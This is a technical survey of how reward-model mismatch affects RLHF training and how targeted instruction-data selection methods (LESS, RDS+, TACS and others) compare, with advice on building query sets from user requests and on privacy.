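The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate in the experiment at picking among the starting policy's answers, but training a policy with them worked poorly. Low accuracy at the start therefore doesn't explain the result. The policy may soon have moved to answers that the reward models ranked incorrectly, or they may have ranked the answers correctly but given them scores that were too close together.

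Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the second possibility. For a given prompt, they define the reward variance as

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely relative to low-scoring ones, so it has little to work with if the scores are nearly equal. Four answers scored 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 may be in perfect order, but they give a much weaker signal than scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 with the middle two in the wrong order.

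Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is now the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance by a factor of 100 without separating the answers any better, so comparing reward models by variance requires putting their scores on a common scale first.

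They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory.

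Low variance would fit the Llama-based results well. Bunched scores would not harm best-of-16 selection, which uses only the order of the answers, but they would slow PPO. Testing this explanation would require measuring the variance in those runs. Either way, a general benchmark can miss the problem. Razin and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning a reward model scores only the training prompts and the policy's own answers, so accuracy measured on other data may mislead.

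### What Nemotron-Cascade changed

Nvidia's developers encountered a more severe prompt mismatch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning one domain at a time. The first stage uses a reward model. Later stages for instruction following, math and programming contests use verifiers, which are programs that check answers.

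The reward model often gave inaccurate or misleading scores on unfamiliar prompts, which made the first stage unstable or caused training to collapse. To avoid this, the prompts for this stage came from the preference data used to train the reward model.

The team also removed math and competitive programming prompts from this stage, because verifiers give more reliable rewards for them. In early experiments, leaving the math prompts in had lowered scores on AIME 2025, a math competition, by 2%. Even a prompt that is familiar to the reward model is a bad choice if the model scores answers to it inaccurately. In the invented example, a prompt ratio of 1 for code would not change the 30% error on code.

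The table shows the 8-billion-parameter thinking model after SFT, after the reward-model stage, and after the next stage, which trains the model to follow instructions. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Test | After SFT | After the reward-model stage | After the instruction stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.6 | 70.3 | 69.0 |
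| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 |

The reward-model stage improved math and programming without any math or programming prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which leaves fewer answers unfinished at the length limit. The same stage lowered the IFEval score by 21 points. They explain that its prompts overlap in meaning with IFEval's, but the reward model gives higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. Prompts closer to IFEval's would not fix this, because the reward model would still score responses on different qualities than the test does.

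Nemotron-Cascade is also a counterexample to a strict rule that the reward model and policy must share a lineage. Its reward model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its policies from Qwen3 base models, yet the ArenaHard score rose by 18 points. This may be because of the reward model's size. Nemotron-Cascade found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better, and it used one with 72 billion parameters, while Malik and colleagues used only 8-billion-parameter reward models for PPO. Nemotron-Cascade also reduced the answer mismatch by removing the policy's reasoning, so the reward model normally scored only the final answer.

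### When prompts closer to the target helped

Ivison and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about prompts. They trained Tülu 2 13B with PPO and tried to improve its math by choosing prompts more similar to the test questions. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, its GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%. With the full set of 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts, the best score was 58%.

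Using math prompts worked only with strong reward models. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with either set of math prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. Even the 70-billion-parameter version trained on UltraFeedback did poorly with math prompts gathered from other datasets, although it worked with GSM8K's.

Next, the researchers tried to improve the policy overall. They added 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 code prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts, then sampled the combined set down to the size of the original. The table shows the results for the four reward models, two of which were trained on a larger mix of preference data.

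| Reward model | GSM8K, original prompts | GSM8K, new mixture | Overall average, original prompts | Overall average, new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, larger mix | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, larger mix | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The overall average fell slightly in every case. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough to cover math and code, so the new prompts mostly displaced prompts for other tasks. A gain in one skill also barely changes the average. GSM8K is one of two tests in one of six categories, so a 4-point gain there alone would raise the overall average by only a third of a point.

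These results are compatible with Nemotron-Cascade's because reinforcement-learning prompts have to match both the target use and the reward model's training data. GSM8K's prompts matched the target use exactly. This helped with the largest reward models, which could judge the answers well enough, but the same prompts were too far from the smaller reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues prioritized matching prompts to the reward model and used verifiers for most of the remaining targets.

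The size of the damage may depend on the KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues used one, while Nemotron-Cascade has none, so misleading scores could change its policies more. But a penalty is not always enough. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy based on Llama 3 8B and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the new mixture cut the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, even though the mixture contained more math. Bad reward scores probably explain this 20-point drop better than the slightly smaller share of other tasks does, though the evidence is a single comparison.

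### When to collect new labels

A developer can tell which mismatch matters by labelling a few hundred new comparisons, using prompts from the reinforcement-learning set and answers from both the starting policy and a later checkpoint. If the reward model is already inaccurate on the starting policy's answers to code prompts, the mismatch is with those prompts. If it is less accurate on the later checkpoint's answers, the policy has moved to answers that the reward model scores less reliably. With 200 comparisons per group and accuracy near 85%, each estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a large problem.

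New preference labels are the right repair when the prompts or answers that matter are rare in the existing data. In the invented example, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain only 500 about code, and adding about 5,800 more code comparisons would raise code's share to 40%. Matching the proportions would not by itself reduce the reward model's error in use, which falls only if the model learns something from the new labels. If it still got 30% of code comparisons wrong, the error measured on the preference data would rise to 15%, matching the error in use.

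Tang and colleagues describe the same two benefits, a better fit to the labelled data and a smaller mismatch with the policy. Their theory doesn't specify how many labels to buy, but it suggests that labels matter most once there are enough prompts and sampled answers that the reward model is the main source of error.

Synthetic labels are a riskier substitute for human ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* tests a method that samples new answers from the policy, labels them synthetically and retrains the reward model. The method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. The researchers had to write their own version of it, so its original developers might have gotten better results.

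### When to reweight old labels

Reweighting corrects for a change in the policy without any new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pause training at intervals and retrain the reward model on its old comparisons, giving each one a weight of

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

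where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. Comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write count for more. The prompt ratio doesn't appear because the method assumes that the prompts have the same distribution throughout, so it can't correct a prompt shift.

Ackermann and colleagues show why even unlimited labels on the SFT model's answers may not be enough. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the SFT model's answers is generally not the best one for the current policy's answers.

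In the experiments, a larger reward model labeled the data and scored the results in place of human judges. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after PPO and 73.6% after the full method, averaged over three runs. On a chat task, the gain was smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

Much of the gain seems to come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run test on summarization, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with the new KL reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights can vary enormously, so the method raises them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The results are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for reweighting alone.

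The reason for such caution is that large weights waste data. If 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the rest about 0.5, all 1,000 together are statistically equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted comparisons, by a standard approximation (the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares). The method also needs the original model's probability for every labelled answer, which a developer who downloads a public preference dataset usually won't have.

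A developer can correct a prompt shift in a similar way by weighting each comparison by its prompt ratio. In the invented example, code comparisons would get a weight of 8 and chat comparisons 0.63, and the 10,000 weighted comparisons would provide about as much information as 2,800 equally weighted ones. Weighting makes sense when the data already contain enough code for the reward model to learn from. If 500 code comparisons are too few, increasing their weight won't add the missing information.

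### When to use a verifier

If a program can check the answer, a verifier avoids most of these problems. A test of whether a number is correct works as well on the policy's latest answers as on its first ones, and it works equally well on prompts that nobody has labelled. For math, a verifier is therefore a better choice than new labels or reweighting.

Its weakness is that it rewards only what it checks. Wang and colleagues found that a verifier for instructions gave full marks to a badly written summary as long as it met the word limit, and training on that reward alone hurt ArenaHard scores. For their thinking models, they combined it with the reward model:

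$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the answer meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the reward model's score, standardized across the policy's answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Any answer that meets the constraints gets a reward between 1 and 2, which is higher than for any answer that doesn't, and the reward model ranks the answers that pass. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its ArenaHard score fell by 3.6 points. For requests such as advice or creative writing, which have no constraint to check, the reward still depends entirely on the reward model.

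## Selecting training examples for a target use

Choosing proportions between whole datasets treats every example in a dataset as equally useful. A developer who has a sample of the requests a model will receive can instead compare each available example with that sample and keep the most relevant ones. On benchmarks, this often beats random selection when only a small number of examples are selected. There is much less evidence for open-ended chat, and most of it comes from a single study.

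### The selection objective

The collection a developer selects from is the *candidate pool*, $D$. The *query set*, $Q$, is a small sample of the target use, with an answer to each of its $M$ prompts. Given a budget of $B$ examples, the aim is to find the subset $S$ of the pool that gives the lowest average loss on the query set after training:

$$\hat S = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S;\, q_j)$$

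Here $\theta_S$ is the model trained on $S$, $q_j$ is a query with its answer, and $\ell$ is the loss on the answer's tokens.

Finding the best subset exactly would take a training run for every possible subset, and there are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100. Practical methods instead turn each example into a vector, measure how similar each candidate is to each query, and use a simple rule to pick candidates from those scores. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the vectors and the rules separately. Earlier studies had changed both at once, along with the pool and the budget, which made their results hard to compare.

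Nayak and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss $L_T$ that the trained model will have on test data $T$ from the target use:

$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \text{further terms}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Selection can shrink the first term but can't affect the second, which is large when the query set doesn't resemble real use. The third term is the training loss, which grows if the selected examples are noisy or contradict each other. The other terms grow if the pool lacks skills that the target use needs. The proof assumes a kind of loss that language models don't use, so the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a way to predict a model's loss.

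### Three ways to represent an example

The method that takes the least compute uses a sentence encoder, a small ready-made model that turns a text into one vector, called an embedding. The similarity of two examples is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, take their vectors from a language model instead. Their method, RDS+, averages the model's final-layer representations $h_i$ of the $L$ tokens in an example, with more weight on later tokens:

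$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i\, h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

In a four-token text, the tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model's representation of a token reflects only that token and the text before it.

Ivison and colleagues also tried comparing only part of each example. Across seven target tasks, the tuned models averaged 43.2 when RDS+ compared only prompts, 45.1 when it compared only answers, and 46.4 when it compared both. Comparing answers may have worked better than comparing prompts because answers show both the task and the style wanted.

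The third method, LESS, estimates how much training on a candidate would reduce the loss on a query. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from a standard approximation. One small training step on candidate $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and the loss on query $q$ by about

$$\ell(q;\theta') - \ell(q;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla\ell(q;\theta)\big\rangle$$

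The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. If the gradients of the candidate and the query point the same way, training on the candidate should also lower the loss on the query.

In practice, LESS first tunes a small set of added parameters on a random 5% of the pool and saves four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes a gradient for every query and a training update for every candidate, then compresses each to 8,192 numbers. It compares the gradients with the updates by cosine similarity rather than the raw product in the formula, because the raw product would favor candidates with short answers, whose gradients tend to be larger. It then adds up the similarities over the checkpoints.

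Comparing gradients can reveal similarities that other methods miss. For a Bengali question about a passage, Xia and colleagues found that word matching and an earlier version of RDS picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS, which compares gradients, picked an English example that also required answering from a supplied passage.

LESS takes a lot of computation, though. Computing gradients for about 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring a pool takes 4.5 times as much computation with LESS as with RDS+. Even with RDS+, scoring 5.8 million candidates takes as much computation as training on about 1.9 million examples. A developer can store the candidates' vectors and reuse them for other targets.

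### Rules for choosing from the scores

The toy example below has two queries, four candidates and a budget of 2.

| Candidate | Similarity to query 1 | Similarity to query 2 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| d | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Doubly greedy* selection, the original rule in LESS, ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any query. It selects a and b, so the best selected match for query 2 has a similarity of only 0.30. *Greedy round-robin* goes through the queries in turn and takes the most similar remaining candidate for each. It selects a for query 1 and c for query 2, covering both queries.

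Ivison and colleagues found that the best matches for grade-school math problems were consistently closer than the best matches for AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. Combining the scores into one ranking would therefore select mostly examples matched to math. When the researchers selected one dataset for seven tasks, picking examples for each task in turn gave an average performance of 50.9, while averaging each candidate's scores across tasks gave 47.9.

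*Optimal transport* gives each query an equal amount of mass to send to candidates, with a penalty that rises with distance, and selects the candidates that receive the most mass. In a simple version, each query splits its mass equally among its $K$ nearest candidates. With $K = 1$, a and c each receive half of the total, as in round-robin. Suppose instead that $K = 2$ and we add a fifth candidate, e, with similarities of 0.88 and 0.55. Candidate e is second-nearest to both queries, so it receives half of the total mass, while a and c receive a quarter each. Transport would therefore take e first, but round-robin would still take a and c.

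Nayak and colleagues tested this version, another that gives less mass to near-duplicates, and one of their own that solves the transport problem directly.

### The 2026 comparison

For most of their tests, Nayak and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on examples selected from a pool of about 198,000. The pool came from the data used to train Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3. They later repeated the tests with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer mixture used to train Olmo 3. The table shows which representation gave the best task scores with round-robin selection.

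| Target task | Queries | Best with the Tülu 2 pool | Best with the Dolci pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 81 | LESS | RDS+ and embeddings often match or beat LESS |
| Codex (programming) | 16 | RDS+, about level with random selection | RDS+ and embeddings often match or beat LESS |
| GSM8K (math) | 8 | RDS+ | RDS+ and embeddings often match or beat LESS |
| TyDi QA (questions about passages) | 9 | LESS | LESS |
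| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 70 | LESS | No stated winner |

The first experiment tested whether candidates closer to the queries are better training data. For each representation and task, the researchers sorted the pool into ten bands from nearest to farthest and trained a model on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the query loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest on all five tasks. With RDS+ and embeddings, the relationship was weak or inconsistent, and the farthest band sometimes had the lowest loss, as with RDS+ on BIG-Bench Hard.

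This comparison somewhat favors LESS, because its gradients estimate how training will change the loss on these same queries. Task scores on separate test questions are a fairer measure. LESS distance also predicted these scores on four of the five tasks, but a lower loss did not always mean a better score. The band nearest by embeddings scored higher than the band nearest by LESS on four tasks, even though its query loss was much higher.

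Very fine distinctions between candidates also seem to matter little. When the researchers split the nearest band into ten smaller ones, LESS still predicted the query loss, but task scores hardly differed across them.

The next experiments used budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, with three training runs for each. Targeted selection was most useful at small budgets. As budgets grew, random selection often caught up, and RDS+ and embeddings sometimes had a higher query loss than random selection. One likely reason is that good matches run out. With GSM8K's eight queries, a budget of 500 means about 63 candidates per query, while a budget of 10,000 means 1,250.

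Nayak and colleagues also prove that an upper limit on the advantage over random selection shrinks as the budget grows. The part of the limit they emphasize is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, that part falls by less than 0.1% between budgets of 500 and 10,000, so it can't explain how quickly random selection caught up. They note that the data may vary in far fewer dimensions, which would make the decline faster.

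With LESS vectors and the Tülu 2 pool, round-robin was the best rule at small budgets and transport was better at large ones. Doubly greedy selection did worst on three tasks. This result does not directly test the original LESS, which averages the gradients of queries from the same subtask before ranking candidates, because Nayak and colleagues treated every query separately. With the Dolci pool, no rule was consistently best. LESS still predicted query loss, but the ranking of methods by task score changed with the model, task and budget. A well-curated pool may contain fewer bad examples for selection to avoid.

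Some targets need no further training. The untuned Qwen3 4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the versions tuned on selected data, so a comparison should include the untuned model as well as random selection.

### Larger pools and a chat target

Nayak and colleagues left out AlpacaEval because judging so many models with GPT would have cost too much. Ivison and colleagues included it, using 50 of its requests as queries and testing on the other 755. They scored the models by the original win rate, which doesn't correct for length. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after tuning on 10,000 examples selected for each target. These examples came from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples, taken from the data gathered for Tülu 2.

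| Selection method | AlpacaEval, small pool | AlpacaEval, large pool | Average of seven tasks, large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.4% | 15.1% | 40.7 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 33.2% | 29.0% | 41.1 |
| Embeddings (GTR encoder) | 16.7% | 43.8% | 46.4 |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed encoder) | 24.0% | 10.9% | 41.6 |
| LESS | 37.9% | – | – |
| IFD | 45.9% | 44.6% | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 42.3% | 53.5% | 50.5 |

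With the large pool, RDS+ had the best win rate and average. Training on the 10,000 examples it selected worked about as well on AlpacaEval as training on the hand-built Tülu 2 mixture of 326,000 (54.4%). RDS+ improved when it had more candidates to choose from, while several other methods got worse.

But much of the chat gain may come from choosing the right sources. FLAN data and Open Orca, which adds GPT-written explanations to FLAN questions, make up 94% of the large pool. Taking equal numbers of examples from each source nearly doubled the win rate without using any queries. IFD, which scores an example by how much the prompt helps a model predict the answer, doesn't use queries either, and it still reached about 45%. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the kind of data it picks, since training on GPT-derived data raises AlpacaEval scores.

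The choice of encoder also mattered. On the large pool, one sentence encoder gave a win rate four times as high as NV-Embed's, even though NV-Embed topped a leaderboard for encoders at the time. An encoder's general quality therefore isn't a reliable guide to how well it will select chat data.

Ivison and colleagues then selected one large dataset for all seven tasks. They chose 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool for Llama 2 7B and 939,000 from the Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, matching the sizes of the hand-built mixtures. They also tried queries from two sets of real users' requests, ArenaHard and WildChat.

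| Training data | Tülu 2 pool: AlpacaEval | Tülu 2 pool: average | Tülu 3 pool: AlpacaEval | Tülu 3 pool: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 43.2% | 47.5 | 72.4% | 74.7 |
| Hand-built mixture | 54.4% | 49.5 | 71.9% | 73.3 |
| RDS+, queries for all seven tasks | 45.6% | 50.9 | 80.2% | 76.1 |
| RDS+, ArenaHard queries | 59.4% | 50.4 | 84.5% | 67.3 |
| RDS+, WildChat queries | 39.3% | 47.8 | – | – |

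With queries for all seven tasks, RDS+ beat both hand-built mixtures on average. On chat, it lost to the older mixture by 9 points and beat the newer one by 8. ArenaHard queries gave the best chat result in both pools, even though none came from AlpacaEval. But with the Tülu 3 pool, they cut the SQuAD score from 90.2 to 66.3 and the TyDi QA score from 72.1 to 49.4. Longer answers, which lose points on both tests, probably explain some of these drops.

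Real requests do not always make good queries for selecting training data. Using WildChat requests as queries led to worse results on AlpacaEval than random selection balanced by source. Ivison and colleagues conclude that a high-quality query set works best, but they did not test why the WildChat set did worse. Its requests may have been less like AlpacaEval's, or its answers may have been worse examples to match. A test on new WildChat requests could have given a different ranking.

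### How far the results apply to chat

These studies support RDS+ as a starting point for chat, but the results on benchmark targets should carry little weight. Eight math problems can represent GSM8K fairly well because its 1,319 test problems are all of one kind. Chat requests vary more, so a sample of fifty might include only one request for a poem, one legal question and one request for a travel plan.

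The objective also fits chat less well, because a request for advice has many good answers, whereas a math problem has one. A model could give excellent advice in different words from the reference and still have a high loss on the query. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss doesn't always mean better performance, especially when answers are long. They also warn that averaging gradients over a long, open-ended answer may weaken LESS.

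The length of the examples each method selects could also affect which method to choose. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS selected shorter examples than RDS+ and embeddings did for all five tasks. Shorter examples may be fine for tasks with brief answers, but they could teach a chat model to give answers that are too short. The longer examples that RDS+ selects may have raised its win rates in Ivison and colleagues' study, since judges tend to prefer long answers. Repeating the chat tests with a correction for answer length would show how much of the gain remains.

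### Newer methods from 2026

Several 2026 papers address weaknesses in LESS. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, found that the examples LESS selects depend heavily on the random data used for the initial tuning. They ran LESS on the same pool and queries with six different samples of that data. Any two runs shared between 7% and 67% of their top 500 candidates. Models trained on the selected data scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on TyDi QA, compared with 62.3 for training on the whole pool.

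Their own method, TACS, tunes a temporary copy of the model on the query set instead. It scores a candidate by how far this tuning reduces the candidate's loss, as a share of where it began:

$$s(z) = \frac{\ell(\theta_1; z) - \ell(\theta_T; z)}{\ell(\theta_1; z)}$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the first saved checkpoint and $\theta_T$ is the last. If a candidate's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, its score is 0.25. Computing the score requires only two checkpoints and no gradients for the candidates. Across four pools and three tasks, TACS was competitive with LESS and used 69% fewer GPU hours.

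Other methods aim for better coverage. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that rewards similarity to the queries and penalizes similarity among the selected examples. Because selection can't supply examples that the pool lacks, the method also generates synthetic ones for the parts of the target that the pool doesn't cover. With a budget of 0.5% of the pool, Mistral 7B matched or beat the same model trained on all the data.

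In *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give more of the budget to concepts that the pretrained model has learned poorly. They argue that a rare concept needs more examples because the model starts out biased toward a wrong alternative. Their method beat seven others in all four combinations of model and budget they tried.

*Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) combines several measures of an example's value and learns how much weight to give each for a given task and model. It estimates an example's usefulness by placing the example in the prompt, to avoid repeated fine-tuning.

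A developer may not need a query set. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) present DataMaster, which selects data using a plain-language description of what is wanted. Language-model agents choose the relevant topics, write filtering rules, and set the criteria for how informative and how good an example must be. In tests on math, medicine and code, training on 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on the entire pool in 12 of 18 cases, and calls to the hosted language model cost less than $5 per selection on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent included for comparison, did better than DataMaster in at least two of the settings. A description such as "medical question answering" also gives much less information about the wanted tone and length than a few sample answers.

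These papers report their results on benchmarks, so they don't settle which method is best for chat.

### Building a query set from real requests

A developer should first decide which users' requests will guide selection and which will test the result. Each user's requests should all go in one group, because people repeat themselves. Suppose one user sends 20 versions of the same request, and the developer assigns each version at random, with equal odds, to one of the two groups. The chance that all 20 end up in the same group is about 1 in 500,000. The test would almost certainly contain requests nearly identical to those that guided selection, so it would overstate how well the model serves new users.

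If colleagues share templates or documents, the developer should split the training and test data by organization rather than by user. They still need to remove near-duplicates that appear in both sets. If the candidate pool includes the product's own logs, the developer must also remove the test users' conversations from it. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's customer data by user and filtered personal information from the training prompts.

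Privacy filtering should start by checking whether users have agreed to this use of their conversations. Software can then find names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, but it misses indirect clues. A message about a rare illness in a small town may identify someone without naming them. A query set is small enough that an authorized person can read all of it and remove such messages.

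Realistic invented details are better replacements than blanks or tags, which could make a query look more similar to candidates that contain the same tags. The test requests need the same treatment, so that filtering doesn't make them differ from the queries.

Selecting data with user queries can expose private information, even though most methods never train the final model on those queries. A hosted encoder receives the text of every query it encodes, and the stored vectors can retain private details. TACS also trains a temporary model on the queries, and the developer should protect or delete that model.

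The next decision is how many requests of each kind to include as queries. With 200 queries and a budget of 10,000, round-robin selects 50 examples for each query. If 60% of the queries ask for edits to a text, about 60% of the examples will be selected because they resemble those requests. A random sample of requests therefore gives each kind roughly its natural share, if a per-user limit keeps a few heavy users from dominating. Rare but important requests, such as reports of an emergency, need extra queries.

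A larger query set is less likely to miss a kind of request. If one kind makes up 2% of requests, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of it, while a sample of 200 has a 2% chance. Ivison and colleagues used between 8 and 500 queries depending on the task, but their main tests did not vary the number within a task, so the results don't show how many queries a chat product needs.

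Each query also needs a good answer, because all three representations use the answer as well as the prompt. An answer copied from the logs will bias selection towards the current model's style, including its faults, so it is better to have someone write or correct the answers in the tone, length and layout that users should get.

Even a carefully chosen query set is too small to replace the selected data. When Xia and colleagues trained Mistral 7B directly on MMLU's 285 queries, its score fell from 62.4 to 58.8.

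### An example from cybersecurity

Cyber threat analysts need a model to do several jobs, such as classifying software vulnerabilities, rating their severity and identifying attack techniques. A query set for this use needs examples of each job, because a selection that covers only vulnerabilities could leave the model unable to identify attack techniques. The answers also have to be factually correct, which similarity scores don't measure.

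Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning*. They began with 3,406 entries from public catalogs of vulnerabilities, software weaknesses and attack techniques, and had a language model turn them into 50,000 requests with answers. They then scored each example for style, by comparing it with a few good answers from the model they planned to tune, and for knowledge, by having a language model check its claims against the catalogs. From the highest-scoring examples, they used optimal transport on gradients to select a subset that covers the different jobs.

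Training on a small set selected by quality score reportedly gave better results on CTIBench, a benchmark of threat-analysis tasks, than training on sets selected by other methods. However, the quality score is a weighted sum of style and knowledge, so good style can make up for wrong facts. The style score adds two similarities and can reach 2, while the knowledge score can reach only 1. With equal weights, an example that scores 1.8 for style and 0.3 for knowledge would rank above one that scores 1.2 and 0.8. Because a wrong answer in this field could leave a system exposed, a developer should reject examples that fail the knowledge check before comparing the rest on style.
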